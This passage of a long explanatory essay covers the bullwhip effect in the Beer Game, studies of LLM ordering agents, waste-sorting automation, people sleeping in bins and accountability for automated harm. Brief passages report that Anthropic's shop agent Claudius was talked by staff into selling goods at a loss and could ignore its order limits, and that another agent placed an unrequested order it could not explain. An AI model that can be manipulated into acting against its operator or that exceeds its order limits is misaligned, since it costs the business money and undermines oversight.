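The Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shows how errors spread through a supply chain. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, who orders from the wholesaler, and so on up to the factory, which brews it. Each week, each player decides only how much to order. The beer takes at least three weeks to arrive. Holding a case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and owing a case to a customer costs a dollar. The team tries to keep its total cost low, but the players may not confer, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

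In the beer distribution game, customer demand changes only once, from four cases a week to eight after the fourth week. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) analysed 11 games played by students and business executives. The factories' orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, four times what customers were buying, then collapsed as unwanted beer piled up. The variance of the factories' orders, a measure of how widely they swung, was 5.5 times that of the retailers'. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings.

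This growth in swings in orders from shop to factory is called the bullwhip effect. Executives at Procter & Gamble coined the term after noticing that orders for Pampers nappies fluctuated far more than sales to parents.

Sterman's players went wrong mainly by forgetting the beer they had already ordered. He compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first has not arrived. On average, the players took account of only about a third of the beer on its way. One factory player ignored all of it and ordered about two-thirds of the shortfall each week for three weeks before any of the new beer arrived. That player's orders reached 50 cases a week, and the factory ended up with 69 cases in stock.

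Afterwards, most players blamed the customers. When Sterman asked them to sketch what customers had bought, they drew a large wave, and some refused to believe that sales had been almost flat. The bullwhip effect remained even when Croson and Donohue (2006) told players how demand would vary and removed the usual operational causes (*Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*). A manager who reviews a computer's orders may have the same habits.

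### Swings without a mistake

Orders can also swing more than sales when every company follows a sensible rule perfectly. Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, worked out by how much. Suppose a shop averages its sales over the last p days and multiplies by L, the number of days its stock has to cover (the delivery time plus one). It then orders enough to bring its stock, including deliveries on the way, up to that target. The result is

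variance of orders / variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

An example with L = 2 and p = 5 shows where the formula comes from. One day the shop sells ten more cartons of milk than usual. It has to replace those ten, and its five-day average has risen by two cartons, which raises its target by four, so it orders 14 extra. Five days later the busy day drops out of the average, the target falls by four, and the shop orders four fewer than usual.

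A single jump of 10 has become a jump of 14 and a dip of 4. Variance depends on squared deviations, and 14² + 4² is 212 while 10² is 100, so the ratio is 2.12, matching the formula. If the wholesaler and the distributor use the same rule and see only the orders placed with them, each multiplies the variance again. After three stages the ratio is at least 2.12³, or about 9.5.

Two remedies reduce the swings, though both have drawbacks. Each stage could average demand over a longer period, or the shop could share its sales figures with everyone above it. Simchi-Levi's MIT lecture slides, *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, give the formula for shared figures, which adds up the values of L across stages instead of multiplying the stages' ratios.

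| Stage | Sees only the orders below, 5-day average | Sees the shop's sales, 5-day average | Sees only the orders below, 20-day average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 2.12 | 2.12 | 1.22 |
| Wholesaler | 4.49 | 3.88 | 1.49 |
| Distributor | 9.53 | 6.28 | 1.82 |

The longer average works best in this example, but a shop that uses it will be slow to notice when customers really do want more milk. Sharing sales figures helps without that drawback. It doesn't end the bullwhip effect, though, because each stage still adjusts its target every time the forecast changes.

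The formula assumes that demand varies randomly around a steady average and that a shop can return surplus stock for free. Chen, Drezner and colleagues write in *The Bullwhip Effect* that simulations suggest the assumption about returns matters little. Their chapter also lists other causes of the effect: companies order in large batches, stock up during promotions, and ask for more than they need when they expect a shortage.

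The effect also appears outside the classroom. Sterman found that American production from 1947 to 1987 fluctuated more in raw materials than in consumer goods. Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, looked for the effect in the records of 4,689 public companies.

A reviewer who checked the shop's order for 14 extra cartons would find no error, because the shop followed a reasonable rule and 14 cartons is not an alarming number. Only someone who compared orders with sales over many weeks would see the problem.

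### AI agents in all four roles

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced all four players with AI agents. Each agent runs on a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots. Every week it receives a written description of its stock, backlog and the latest order from the player below, and replies with the number of cases to order. The researchers compared the agents with more than 100 Georgia Tech students, in 12 cohorts, who had played the same game.

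Older models did badly in a 20-week game. Agents using GPT-4o mini ran up more than twice the costs of the average student team, and those using Llama 3.3 ran up almost four times as much. Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. Newer models beat the students' average, and did better still when the researchers told every agent what customers had bought that week and capped its spending.

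| Player | Average cost, unaided | Average cost with customer sales and a spending cap |
|---|---|---|
| Student teams | 3,207 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,063 |
| Qwen | 728 | 652 |

The best result, 652, is 80% below the students' average. It came from a small model that the paper calls Qwen-3 4B in the text and Qwen2.5 3B in its detailed results.

Most of the student teams did better than their average suggests. Of the 11 teams counted, five had costs below 1,100, while four had costs above 4,700 and pulled the average up. The median team's cost was 1,735, and seven of the 11 did better than GPT-5 mini did unaided. One team finished at about 696, slightly better than Qwen did unaided. The researchers excluded a twelfth team, whose cost of 208,920 they treated as an anomaly and would have raised the average much further.

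A formula may be a fairer comparison for an AI agent than human players are. Sterman's simple ordering rule cost about a tenth as much as his human teams, and it would place the same order every time it faced the same figures. He chose the settings that worked best in that game, so a company couldn't expect to match the result. But restocking software has long used rules of this kind, and outperforming students doesn't show that an agent can outperform those rules.

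More information did not always help the agents. Telling them the current week's customer sales cut costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of how much sales varied helped GPT-4o mini a great deal, but the more advanced models did worse with the extra material than with the current week's figure alone. A company would have to test which data to give its agents, since data that helps a human buyer may not help an agent.

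### The same game, thirty times

A company that installs an agent sees only one run of events, so it needs to know how much results vary as well as their average. Long and colleagues therefore ran a 25-week game 30 times for each model, with the same customers, instructions and starting stock.

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
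| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

The worst runs cost about twice the average, even though the game was the same each time. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same description of a warehouse can lead to an order for eight cases in one run and twelve in another.

The researchers call the growth of these differences the agent bullwhip. It concerns how much the order for a given week differs between identical games, whereas the ordinary bullwhip concerns how much orders swing from week to week within one game. In any one week, the retailer's orders barely differed between games, but the distributor's and the factory's differed widely. The differences between games also grew over the weeks for each company, because an odd order in week 5 changes the stock that the agent has to manage in week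 10.

Two sources of variation contribute to it:

variance of orders = variance from customers' demand + average variance from the agents' own decisions

To isolate the agents' contribution, the researchers ran games in which customers bought exactly four cases every week. Orders still varied, most of all at the factory. The researchers call this remaining variation the decision bullwhip.

They also proved, for a simplified chain, that the same process amplifies both swings in customer demand and the agents' randomness. In their model, each stage forecasts with a weighted average that favours recent orders. If stock has to cover two weeks and the latest week gets a third of the weight, each stage multiplies the variance it receives by at least 2.87. Suppose each agent also adds random noise with a variance of 1 to its stock target. Even if customer demand is constant, the variance of orders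 is then at least 2 for the retailer, 7.7 for the wholesaler, 24 for the distributor and 71 for the factory. The retailer's figure is 2 because an extra case ordered this week means one fewer the next, so each random change affects two orders.

#### Why asking again didn't help

A common way to make a language model's answers more consistent is to ask it the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 answers for each order and then with 100. The runs still differed widely, and extreme orders still appeared. Taking the median answer instead gave similar results.

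Their explanation is that the models lacked a sound ordering policy. Like Sterman's players, the models overreacted to backlogs and neglected beer already on its way. If most of the 100 answers contain the same mistake, the voted answer will contain it too. Similarly, a second ticket reviewer in New York would not have helped if they had used the same wrong map. Voting can reduce the randomness in a single order, but the supply chain amplifies whatever error remains.

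### What a spending cap and further training achieved

The researchers then capped each agent's spending over the whole game at twice the value of everything customers would buy. When an agent ran short of beer and tried to place a huge order, the cap forced a smaller one, so less of the overreaction reached the next company up the supply chain.

They also tried training the model further with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model played many simulated games with random customer demand. GRPO compared decisions across a group of games, making those that led to lower costs more likely and those that led to higher costs less likely. All four roles shared one model during training, so the procedure could learn from the whole chain. Afterwards, each agent saw only its own stock and orders.

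| Qwen in the 25-week game | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Spending cap | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Training on the whole chain | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The cap cut the highest cost by 45% and more than halved the variation, without any change to the model. In the separate set of games behind the comparison with students, a cap alone also reduced average costs for less capable models, by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 3% for Qwen, which already ordered sensibly. Llama's results remained erratic, though their standard deviation fell from 46% to 37% of the average.

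Training produced the lowest costs, but only when it covered the whole chain. When the researchers trained a separate model for each role to reduce that role's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training. Training the whole chain together would be hard for real companies, because a shop and its suppliers are usually separate businesses that don't show each other their costs. Four companies could each buy an agent that performs well in its own tests and still get large swings when the agents trade with one another.

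These results are good evidence that a limit can prevent expensive panics, but weaker evidence that a company could choose the right one. The researchers knew in advance that customers would buy 184 cases in 25 weeks, so they could set the limit at twice the right number. A retailer has to guess, and a limit that is too high will rarely stop anything, while one that is too low will leave shelves empty when demand really rises. Long and colleagues accept that choosing the limit is difficult. Signal engineers can set the minimum green times in Dublin's SCATS more easily, because the time a driver needs to clear a junction doesn't change suddenly the way demand for a product can.

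Thirty games are also too few to rule out a rare disaster. By the rule of thumb used earlier for traffic trials, disasters could happen in up to one game in ten and still not appear in 30 games.

### More freedom at the factory, less in the shop?

In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) ran 240 ten-week Beer Games to test whether agents should have the same freedom at every stage. They wrote five sets of instructions, from one that put the user in charge of every decision to one that told the agent to act entirely alone. In each game, they varied the instructions at one stage and kept the other three at the middle level.

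They scored each agent's autonomy from 0 to 1, using the share of tasks it created for itself and the share it completed without consulting the user. The scores are a better guide to autonomy than the agents' instructions, which the agents didn't always follow closely. Most scores were high, with an average of 0.83.

| Stage | Average cost | Change in cost as the score rises by 0.1 | Statistically significant? |
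|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | €308 | −€20 | No |
| Distributor | €211 | −€21 | Yes |
| Wholesaler | €190 | +€6 | No |
| Retailer | €157 | +€7 | Yes |

Giving agents more autonomy lowered costs near the factory but raised them near the customer. Trumpler and colleagues suggest that companies far from the customer face more uncertainty and so gain more from an agent that plans for itself. They recommend giving agents more freedom at those companies and keeping closer human oversight in the shop.

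The experiment can't support the advice about oversight because the "user" in these games was a line of code that approved every request. Consulting it gave an agent no new information, so the lower costs in the shop can't have come from a person catching a bad order. They may reflect the cautious wording of the instructions. The evidence for the pattern is also weak, as only two of the four stages showed a clear trend and few agents scored low enough to show what limited autonomy does.

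The study therefore does not compare limits with reviewers. Long and colleagues don't either. They compared capped agents with uncapped ones, and with students who did all the ordering themselves. Neither experiment had a person approving or rejecting an agent's orders.

### Outside the simulations

Most of the evidence on AI ordering agents comes from games like these. *AIM-Bench* (2025) also tests them with the Beer Game, along with simulated warehouse networks. Retailers have little reason to publish their ordering mistakes, and the documented real cases are small.

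The best account is Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a test of the AI company's own product in which an agent called Claudius stocked and ran a small shop in its San Francisco office in 2025. The company concluded that the agent had made "too many mistakes to run the shop successfully". In a follow-up that December, Anthropic (2025) said that the shop had lost money and that employees had talked the agent into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

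Claudius was told to limit its orders. In *Project Vend*, a blog post about the experiment, Willison quotes its instructions, which said that the shop could hold about 30 of each product and added, "Do not make orders excessively larger than this." The agent in the Beer Game could not break its cap, but Claudius could misread or ignore this instruction. A limit on order size also could not stop Claudius from selling too cheaply. The Decoder reports that the shop later became profitable, after better software and more bureaucracy, but that people could still manipulate the agent.

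A wrong order can look quite normal. In November 2026, an investor, Matt Smith, gave an AI agent a photograph of his shopping list and received 72 eggs, which were not on the list. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the agent's admission that it had no good explanation. Four cartons of 18 would pass almost any limit on a grocery order. They also passed a human check of a kind, since according to the agent's message Smith had paid for the basket himself.

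### What a limit lets through

A limit on each order catches an agent that asks for 1,000 cartons instead of 100. It misses mistakes of ordinary size, and the Beer Game shows how much harm they can do. Suppose a shop normally orders 100 cartons of milk a week and has a limit of 300 per order. Its first order is late, so the agent orders 200 cartons three weeks in a row. Every order is under the limit, but by the third week 600 cartons are on their way, enough for six weeks.

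A better limit would cap the combined stock in the shop and on order. With a cap of 400 cartons, the software would block the third order. This limit targets the error that both Sterman's players and the AI agents made, which was failing to count what they had already ordered.

| Mistake | Cap on each order | Cap on stock plus orders on the way | A manager who reads the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the normal amount | Catches it | Catches it | Probably catches it |
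| A reasonable order, repeated before the first arrives | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it only by checking what is on the way |
| Too little of a product | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it only by knowing that demand is about to rise |
| A normal amount of the wrong product | Misses it | Usually misses it | Catches it only by comparing it with the shop's needs |

A manager does better than a preset limit only when she knows something the software doesn't, such as that a school next door is about to reopen. Otherwise she may well do worse. The average student team lost to the newer agents, and the experiments on human and AI decisions found that when the AI is better at a task, people who can overrule it tend to lower its accuracy. In the earlier test of whether review is worthwhile, her chance of catching a plausible wrong order is close to zero, so checking every order costs more than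 it saves.

Small errors also get harder to recognise as they move up the chain. If the shop's agent orders ten cartons too many, and each company above it uses the five-day rule, the wholesaler orders 14 extra, the distributor about 20 and the factory about 27. Each manager sees a modest rise that is consistent with the order from the company below.

A manager's time is better spent on the overall pattern of orders. Once a month, she could compare how much a shop's orders vary with how much its sales vary. Orders that vary two or three times as much as sales would suggest that the forecast is too jumpy or that the agent keeps reacting to its own shortages, even if every order was under the limit. She could then lengthen the averaging period or arrange for the supplier to see the shop's till data.

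People also need to step in when a limit is wrong. Before a storm, a shop may need five times its usual amount of bottled water, and a cap that cuts the order would leave people without it. A large order can usually wait an hour, so the software could send it to a buyer instead of cutting it. But a storm warning would push hundreds of shops over their limits on the same morning, and the buyers would face the kind of queue that Waymo's assistants did. It would be quicker for one buyer to read the forecast and raise the limit on water for the whole region.

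## What people at the bin and the sorting line notice

The buyer who raises the limit on bottled water knows that storms matter and where to find a forecast. People also notice things they weren't looking for. A bin lorry driver, for example, may feel that a bin of cardboard is far too heavy and find a man asleep in it. Waste is hard to monitor with sensors because almost anything can turn up in it, and a sensor measures only what somebody chose in advance.

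### Picking cartons off a belt

In an automated sorting plant, a camera photographs the waste on a belt, software identifies the objects worth recovering, and a robot lifts them off. The camera then photographs the next stretch of belt.

Maletić and Vasiljević (2026), in *Training-free Suction Grasp Detection for Deformed Aseptic Cartons*, tested these steps on crushed drinks cartons at the University of Zagreb. A person types a description of the target, and an AI model marks every matching object in the picture. A second model traces each object's outline. Using a depth camera, the software then scores each point on the carton for how well a suction cup would stick there:

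score = flatness × alignment with the cup

Both factors run from 0 to 1, so a flat panel facing sideways and a crumpled one facing the cup both score close to zero. The robot chooses the point nearest the middle of the carton among those that should seal, because an off-centre load can twist the cup loose.

The researchers set out 35 scenes of mixed packaging containing 175 cartons. The model recognised 146 of them (83.4%), and the robot picked up 127 of those (87.0%), or 72.6% of all the cartons. A real belt would be harder, because the researchers avoided deep piles and the model took more than five seconds to analyse each picture.

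A plant that relied on this system's log would overrate its performance. The log would show 146 cartons found and 127 picked, a success rate of 87%. It would leave out the 29 cartons that the model overlooked, so somebody has to look at what stays on the belt to count them. Queensland's camera records similarly leave out the drivers that its software missed.

Some figures for commercial machines are much higher. *A Real-World Grasping-in-Clutter Performance Evaluation Benchmark for Robotic Food Waste Sorting* (2026) cites "up to 99%" accuracy for AMP Robotics, which makes sorting robots. That is the best case, and it may count only the objects the machine picked. In controlled trials of an electronic waste sorter, *A.R.I.S* (2026) reports recovering 89% of metals, 85% of circuit boards and 79% of plastics, and treats the missed plastics as a small loss because they are worth little.

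For *SortWaste*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) filmed unseparated household rubbish on a belt at a Portuguese plant, just before it reached the manual sorters, and labelled more than 87,000 objects. For plastics, the best detector scored 59.7% on a measure that falls with missed objects and false alarms. It did considerably worse when the belt was cluttered.

The labels covered eight materials, such as PET bottles and metal cans. A detector trained this way normally treats everything without a label as background, so it learns to ignore a kitchen knife much as it ignores the belt. The Zagreb system is more flexible because an operator could add "gas canister" to the typed description without retraining, but someone still has to think of adding it.

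A person hired to pull out bottles can notice a gas canister without being told to look for one, and can stop the belt. None of these studies tested people on the same belt, so they don't show how often this happens. It may not happen often, since people tend to miss rare objects in cluttered scenes even when looking for them.

### Batteries hidden in the rubbish

Lithium batteries are hard for both cameras and pickers to find because items such as vapes can be hidden in tied bags. A thin separator keeps a battery's electrodes apart. According to Resource Recycling (2026), a lorry's compactor or a loader's wheels can damage the separator, and if the electrodes then touch, the battery can heat up rapidly and catch fire.

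Counts of these fires are rough. Ryan Fogelman, a partner at a fire-suppression company, recorded 448 fires at waste and recycling sites in the United States and Canada in 2025, the most since he began counting in 2016, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Vapes a ‘Relentless’ Source of Trash Fires*. His count covers fires from every cause, and he has a commercial interest in the subject. Murray's *Vapes and e-waste blamed for surge in battery fires at waste sites* reports more than 1,200 battery fires in bin lorries and at waste sites in the UK over 12 months, a figure from about 2024. *Understanding the Risk of Lithium-Ion Battery Fires* (Gilbert, Fang and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, estimates that fires from consumer lithium batteries are growing by about 10% a year and says that current reporting substantially underestimates the problem.

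An X-ray sensor can find batteries better than a person at the belt, because X-rays show what is inside a casing. *Battery detection of XRay images using transfer learning* (2026) reports a precision of 94%, meaning that 94% of the objects its software marked as batteries were batteries. Precision doesn't measure how many batteries the software missed. An earlier system described in the paper had a precision of 89% and found 81% of the batteries, so it missed about one in five.

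Precision also falls when batteries are rare. Suppose a belt carries 100,000 objects a day, including 100 batteries. If a scanner catches 81 of the batteries and wrongly flags 1% of everything else, it raises 1,080 alarms, and only 7.5% of them are real. Stopping the belt for each alarm would be impractical, but the machine could push the flagged objects aside for a person to check, which is far more manageable than checking all 100,000.

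A scanner at the plant checks waste too late to prevent a fire in the collection truck. City of Roseville's *Three truck fires. One cause* (2026) reports that by mid-April, batteries had set fire to loads in the Californian city's trucks three times that year.

### The danger of the work

Anyone who wants to keep people at the belt has to consider the risk of injury and death, which is high across the waste sector. According to *Waste statistics in Great Britain, 2025* (2025), from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the fatal injury rate averaged 3.29 per 100,000 waste workers over five years, about 8.2 times the rate for all industries. HSE also estimates that about 4,000 waste workers suffered non-fatal injuries. Circular Online's *Waste and recycling still among most dangerous sectors to work in* reports that six workers died in 2025/26, a rate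 of 5.47 against 0.37 for all industries, though with so few deaths the rate can change a lot from year to year. In the United States, waste workers are injured at more than twice the average private-sector rate, according to *Safety in focus* (Lane, 2026).

These figures don't show how many injuries sorting robots would prevent. Moving vehicles caused 53% of the British deaths over the five years, and taking pickers off the belt would prevent few of those. The stronger argument for automating the belt is the slower harm to workers' health. *Occupational health in the era of climate change and the green transition* describes recycling workers' exposure to toxic metals, noise, repetitive movements and airborne particles from decaying waste, and links handling household waste to impaired lung function.

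Researchers have done little to measure how much automation helps. According to *Deploying artificial intelligence for occupational and environmental health in waste management*, a 2026 review, studies inferred the health benefits instead of assessing them medically, and only 3.7% addressed the risk of physical injury. Even so, the hazards are real, and robots don't breathe the dust. It is hard to justify keeping someone in it all day for an occasional useful observation if a short inspection would find most of the same things.

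On the road, the safety benefit is more direct. Many lorries now have a mechanical arm that lets the driver empty bins from the cab, which keeps workers out of traffic, according to National Academies' *Automated Applications for Infrastructure Owner-Operator Fleets* (2024). With small household bins, the arm adds little risk of missing someone asleep inside, because people usually shelter in commercial bins of 660 litres or more.

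Automatic equipment can also injure the crew. Coventry Coroner's Court's *David Carpenter Prevention of future deaths report* (2024) concerns a 60-year-old collector who died in an accident involving a lorry with an automatic bin lift. Manufacturers have since offered software that stops the compactor if the lift catches a person. BBC News' *Thousands of bin lorries yet to be upgraded after death* reports orders for about 500 vehicles. The UK has 8,000 to 10,000 similar lorries on its streets, though not all have the automatic lift. Carpenter's family want the update to be compulsory.

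### People asleep in bins

People who need somewhere to sleep are drawn to large bins of dry cardboard, and a lorry emptying the bin may tip them into its compactor. The Environmental Services Association's *Hundreds of “near-miss” incidents involving people sleeping in bins each year* (2025) reports that some of the association's largest members each record around 400 near misses a year.

Official advice relies mainly on what crews can see. According to HSE's *Preventing people getting into large waste and recycling bins*, a look inside is enough if crews know what waste to expect and watch for signs of disturbance, such as a bag or blanket. HSE advises against rummaging through the contents. The Environmental Services Association also tells crews to look for a pallet beside the bin, which somebody may have used as a step.

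A careful check can still miss someone inside a bin. In May 2024 a driver in Chester looked into a cardboard bin, called out and shook it on the lorry's forks, which HSE's *A matter of life and death* (2025) describes as proper procedure. Vitalij Maceljuch, 36, was inside, and staff found his body only when it reached a conveyor belt at a recycling depot.

#### A weight that nobody compared

In 2016 Corrie McKeague, a 23-year-old serviceman, died after climbing into a bin behind a bakery in Bury St Edmunds. The lorry's lift recorded the bin's weight as 116 kg, compared with an average of about 15 kg over 13 earlier collections. In *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, the coroner, Parsley (2022), was concerned that no automatic system recognised such a difference.

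The waste company, Biffa (2022), replied that its equipment weighs a bin before and after emptying to calculate the weight of the contents, but can't compare the result with earlier collections. It said that adding this would take a significant redesign and was not feasible in the near term. The recorded weight could also be wrong. According to The Independent, Biffa first gave police a figure of 11 kg because nobody had cleared a device in the lorry before the driver's shift.

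In May 2018, Philip Carling, a driver in Cardiff, lifted the lid of a bin, saw a few pieces of cardboard and began to pull the bin towards the lorry. It felt much too heavy for what he had seen, so he looked again and found a man asleep under the cardboard (Gladding, Rolph and Wright, 2020, *Research into the issues associated with people sleeping in waste containers*). Grundon's *New campaign highlights the silent danger of sleeping in bins* reports that one of the company's drivers also found a sleeper in December 2024 after noticing that a bin was heavy.

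Carling felt the weight because he was moving the bin by hand. A driver who stays in the cab while the forks lift a bin would need an alarm, and false alarms would take little time to check. Suppose a driver empties 100 large bins in a shift, and the lift stops whenever a bin weighs 40 kg more than its average. If wet cardboard sets off the alarm three times and each check takes three minutes, he loses nine minutes. The lift would have stopped for McKeague's bin, which was about 100 kg over. The alarm would work less well for bins whose weight normally varies a lot, and a driver who has had two false alarms that night may look less carefully the third time.

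#### How often crews find people

In the survey by Gladding and colleagues, crews found the person before loading the bin in 93% of cases in 2019, up from 61% in 2014. But only 15 organisations had found anyone in the previous year, and the researchers concede that companies already aware of the problem may have been more likely to respond. The survey also couldn't count people nobody found.

Death counts give another rough check. The McKeague inquest heard of 740 reports of people in bins over six years, which is about ten a month, although the coroner's report says ten a week. Circular Online's *New Health & Safety Technology in the Waste Industry* counts 20 deaths in the UK in a decade. At that rate there would be about 12 deaths in six years, or one for roughly every 60 reports. Crews probably prevent many deaths, though some of the people reported would have woken and climbed out anyway.

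The same article describes a sensor that fits onto a bin and shows a red light if movement, gas, temperature or humidity suggests somebody has got in. Companies were trying it in six cities, but the article gives no results. A sensor like this could find someone sleeping silently under the cardboard whom a driver's check would miss, so it would be worth testing against those checks.

Sometimes a passer-by, rather than the crew or a sensor, gives the warning. The Los Angeles Times article *Firefighters rescue dumpster diver trapped for hours inside San Francisco garbage truck* (2026) reports that a passer-by heard yelling shortly before 4:15 one September morning and flagged down the driver, who had already run the compactor once. Firefighters took two hours to free the man, who was conscious when they got him out.

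Grundon's *The risks of sleeping in bins* describes a hazard that was easy to overlook. A driver checked a bin before emptying it and found a man inside, who came out unharmed. The man said he normally listened for a diesel engine as a warning, but he hadn't heard this lorry because it was electric. A sensor might have detected him, but the company wouldn't have learned from it that its quieter lorries had removed his warning.

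### Cameras that flag households

Cameras on recycling lorries are used to detect a different problem, the wrong items in household bins. Tacoma, in Washington state, began a two-year trial in August 2025 with a federal grant of $1.8 million (City of Tacoma, 2025). A camera photographs the contents of each bin as it is emptied, software identifies items that don't belong, and the resident receives a postcard with a picture.

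The Star's *US city officials to use AI cameras to check recycling bin* (2025) reports that a review takes place before a postcard goes out, and that the city sends a more general postcard if the review can't confirm which customer a bin belongs to. Software blurs faces and number plates. It is less clear whether a person checks that the software has identified the item correctly. The notices are educational, so a mistake may annoy a household but doesn't cost it money.

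The only error rate available comes from Michigan, which used cameras from the same supplier, Prairie Robotics. The State of Michigan's *High tech tools promise residential recycling improvements* (2023) calls the software highly accurate because fewer than 0.5% of households that receive a notice typically report an error. But like the cancelled fines in Western Australia, this figure includes only people who complained, and few are likely to dispute a postcard. If one in ten wrongly accused households complained, a complaint rate of 0.5% would mean that 5% of notices were wrong.

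The notices seem to change behaviour. The State of Michigan's *East Lansing finds an intelligent solution to household recycling errors* (2024) reports that contamination fell by nearly a quarter among some households in a 24-week trial. Recycling Product News reports that it fell by 23% in the Central Okanagan, a region of British Columbia, and that 35.6% of residents improved after a single postcard. Inspectors who walk the route and open bins by hand can cost up to twice as much as cameras, according to an estimate in Waste Dive.

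Errors matter more when they can lead to a fine. The Central Okanagan finds the address from the bin's GPS position, and a household that ignores its postcard may be fined, according to Global News. The location doesn't always identify the right household. When several bins stand together in Nillumbik, near Melbourne, and the lorry's camera spots a problem in one, the council writes to every household likely to use that spot, according to its *Bin inspections and feedback*. That is reasonable for a letter of advice, but fining all of those households would be unfair.

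Contesting a fine can also be risky, so an innocent household may well decide to pay. The Connexion's *AI cameras used to track household recycling errors in France* reports that anyone who contests a €35 sorting fine goes before a judge, who may raise it to €150.

These cameras also depend on a list of contaminants. In an Auckland trial, the software recognised three: plastic bags, rubbish bags and textiles, according to Newshub's *Auckland waste* (2024). A newer system from truck maker McNeilus recognises more than 80, according to Recycling Product News' *McNeilus expands smart refuse collection with AI-enabled contamination sorting*. For listed items, a camera that sees the load tumbling into the lorry may do better than a collector who lifts the lid and sees only the top layer. But the collector can notice something unlisted, such as a leaking drum of chemicals, before it goes into the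 lorry.

### Pauses, samples and crew reports

The right to stop a machine is useful only if people have time to use it. HSE tells companies to make sure collectors know how to stop the compactor. But on some lorries like the one that collected McKeague's bin, compaction began as soon as the bin tipped, so the driver couldn't follow the instruction to check the load first. The viewing window was also too high for an average driver and had become opaque.

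A camera inside the lorry would solve only part of this problem. Resource's *Three people a week found sleeping in Biffa bins* reports that some vehicles lift bins up to six metres before emptying them, so the fall alone could injure someone. It is safer to stop the lift before the bin tips. Vision Systems Design's *c-Trace Develops Mobile Inspection System for Organic Waste Disposal* describes a German system that scans food and garden waste as the lorry lifts the bin, and sets the bin down full if it finds too much contamination. Crew members used to make this check. It should be possible to build a similar system that sets a bin down if it is 100 kg too heavy.

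At a sorting plant, a worker with good protective equipment could spend a short time each shift checking a sample of what the robots left behind, while the belt is stopped. This would reveal the missed cartons that the robots' logs omit. The worker should also write down anything unexpected, because a checklist can have gaps. After a man's body was discovered at a Stoke-on-Trent recycling plant in 2017, the coroner found that the industry's checklist for supervising collections left out checking bins for people, so a supervisor could have ticked every box for a crew that never looked inside (Jones, 2021, *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*).

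Sensors can also reduce the number of visits. Derby City Council is replacing scheduled litter bin rounds with sensors that predict when each bin will need emptying. Litter bins are too small to sleep in, but a company that used such sensors in large commercial bins could leave some untouched for weeks, and HSE lists long periods without emptying as a risk factor. A maximum interval between visits would limit that risk.

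Crews' observations also need to reach other crews. One organisation told Gladding and colleagues that it found people in bins every day but kept no records. The researchers recommend storing local knowledge on drivers' handheld devices, so that a driver new to a route knows which bins people sleep in. HSE encourages companies to record and share such incidents, but the law requires reports only of deaths and serious injuries. Once a driver reports that a sleeper didn't hear an electric lorry, the company can tell every crew to sound the horn before lifting a large bin.

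## Who answers for a decision that nobody made

When the lorry lifted the bin that held Corrie McKeague, nobody decided to ignore its abnormal weight. No person or program was assigned to check why it was so heavy.

After harm like this, people want an explanation, and they want the decision reversed if that is still possible. They may also want someone to be liable, which means having to pay compensation or face punishment. Getting one doesn't guarantee the others. A delivery company might restore a rider's account within the hour without finding out why its software blocked him, and an insurer might pay for a crash that nobody can explain. All three become harder to get when several organisations run a loop together.

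### One crash, five companies

*Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (Norval, Cobbe and Singh, 2021) describes a hypothetical crash in a city full of connected devices. A car runs a red light and injures a pedestrian. The street lights are unusually dim, and the ambulance is slow because software had just sent it out of the area. An investigator finds that five companies were involved.

| Company | What went wrong | What it could say in its defence |
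|---|---|---|
| Carmaker | The car detected neither the red light nor the pedestrian | The driver should have watched the road and updated the software |
| Supplier of the car's vision model | The car's seven-month-old copy worked badly in dim light | It had told the carmaker about dim light and the need for updates |
| Street-light contractor | It dimmed the lights on a busy road | A mapping service that had always been reliable reported an empty street |
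| Mapping service | An update corrupted its traffic data | Other companies chose to rely on the data without a backup |
| Ambulance dispatcher | Staff had not told the system about the sporting event | It used several sources of data, and the live ones were wrong |

No company can explain the crash alone, because none could see what the others' systems were doing. The investigator succeeds because the companies kept records, as the carmaker's contracts with its suppliers required. A real investigator might find that one supplier had deleted its logs and another was in a different country.

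Liability is harder to settle. Every company made a mistake, but each can point to someone else. The vision model's supplier knew the model worked badly in dim light but had little control over which version the cars ran. The carmaker also knew, but it left updates to drivers. The driver is the easiest to blame because only the driver was at the scene.

The council wanted the lights dimmed to save electricity, but it has little power to reverse what followed. It can't correct the mapping service's data or retrain the vision model. It could set a minimum brightness for the street lights that would hold even when somebody else's data was wrong.

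### The test car in Tempe

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the human operator nearest the machine often takes the blame despite having limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the operator similarly absorbs blame, which protects the reputation of the technology. Elish is writing about how the press and public assign blame, not about legal liability, though she thinks the first can influence the second.

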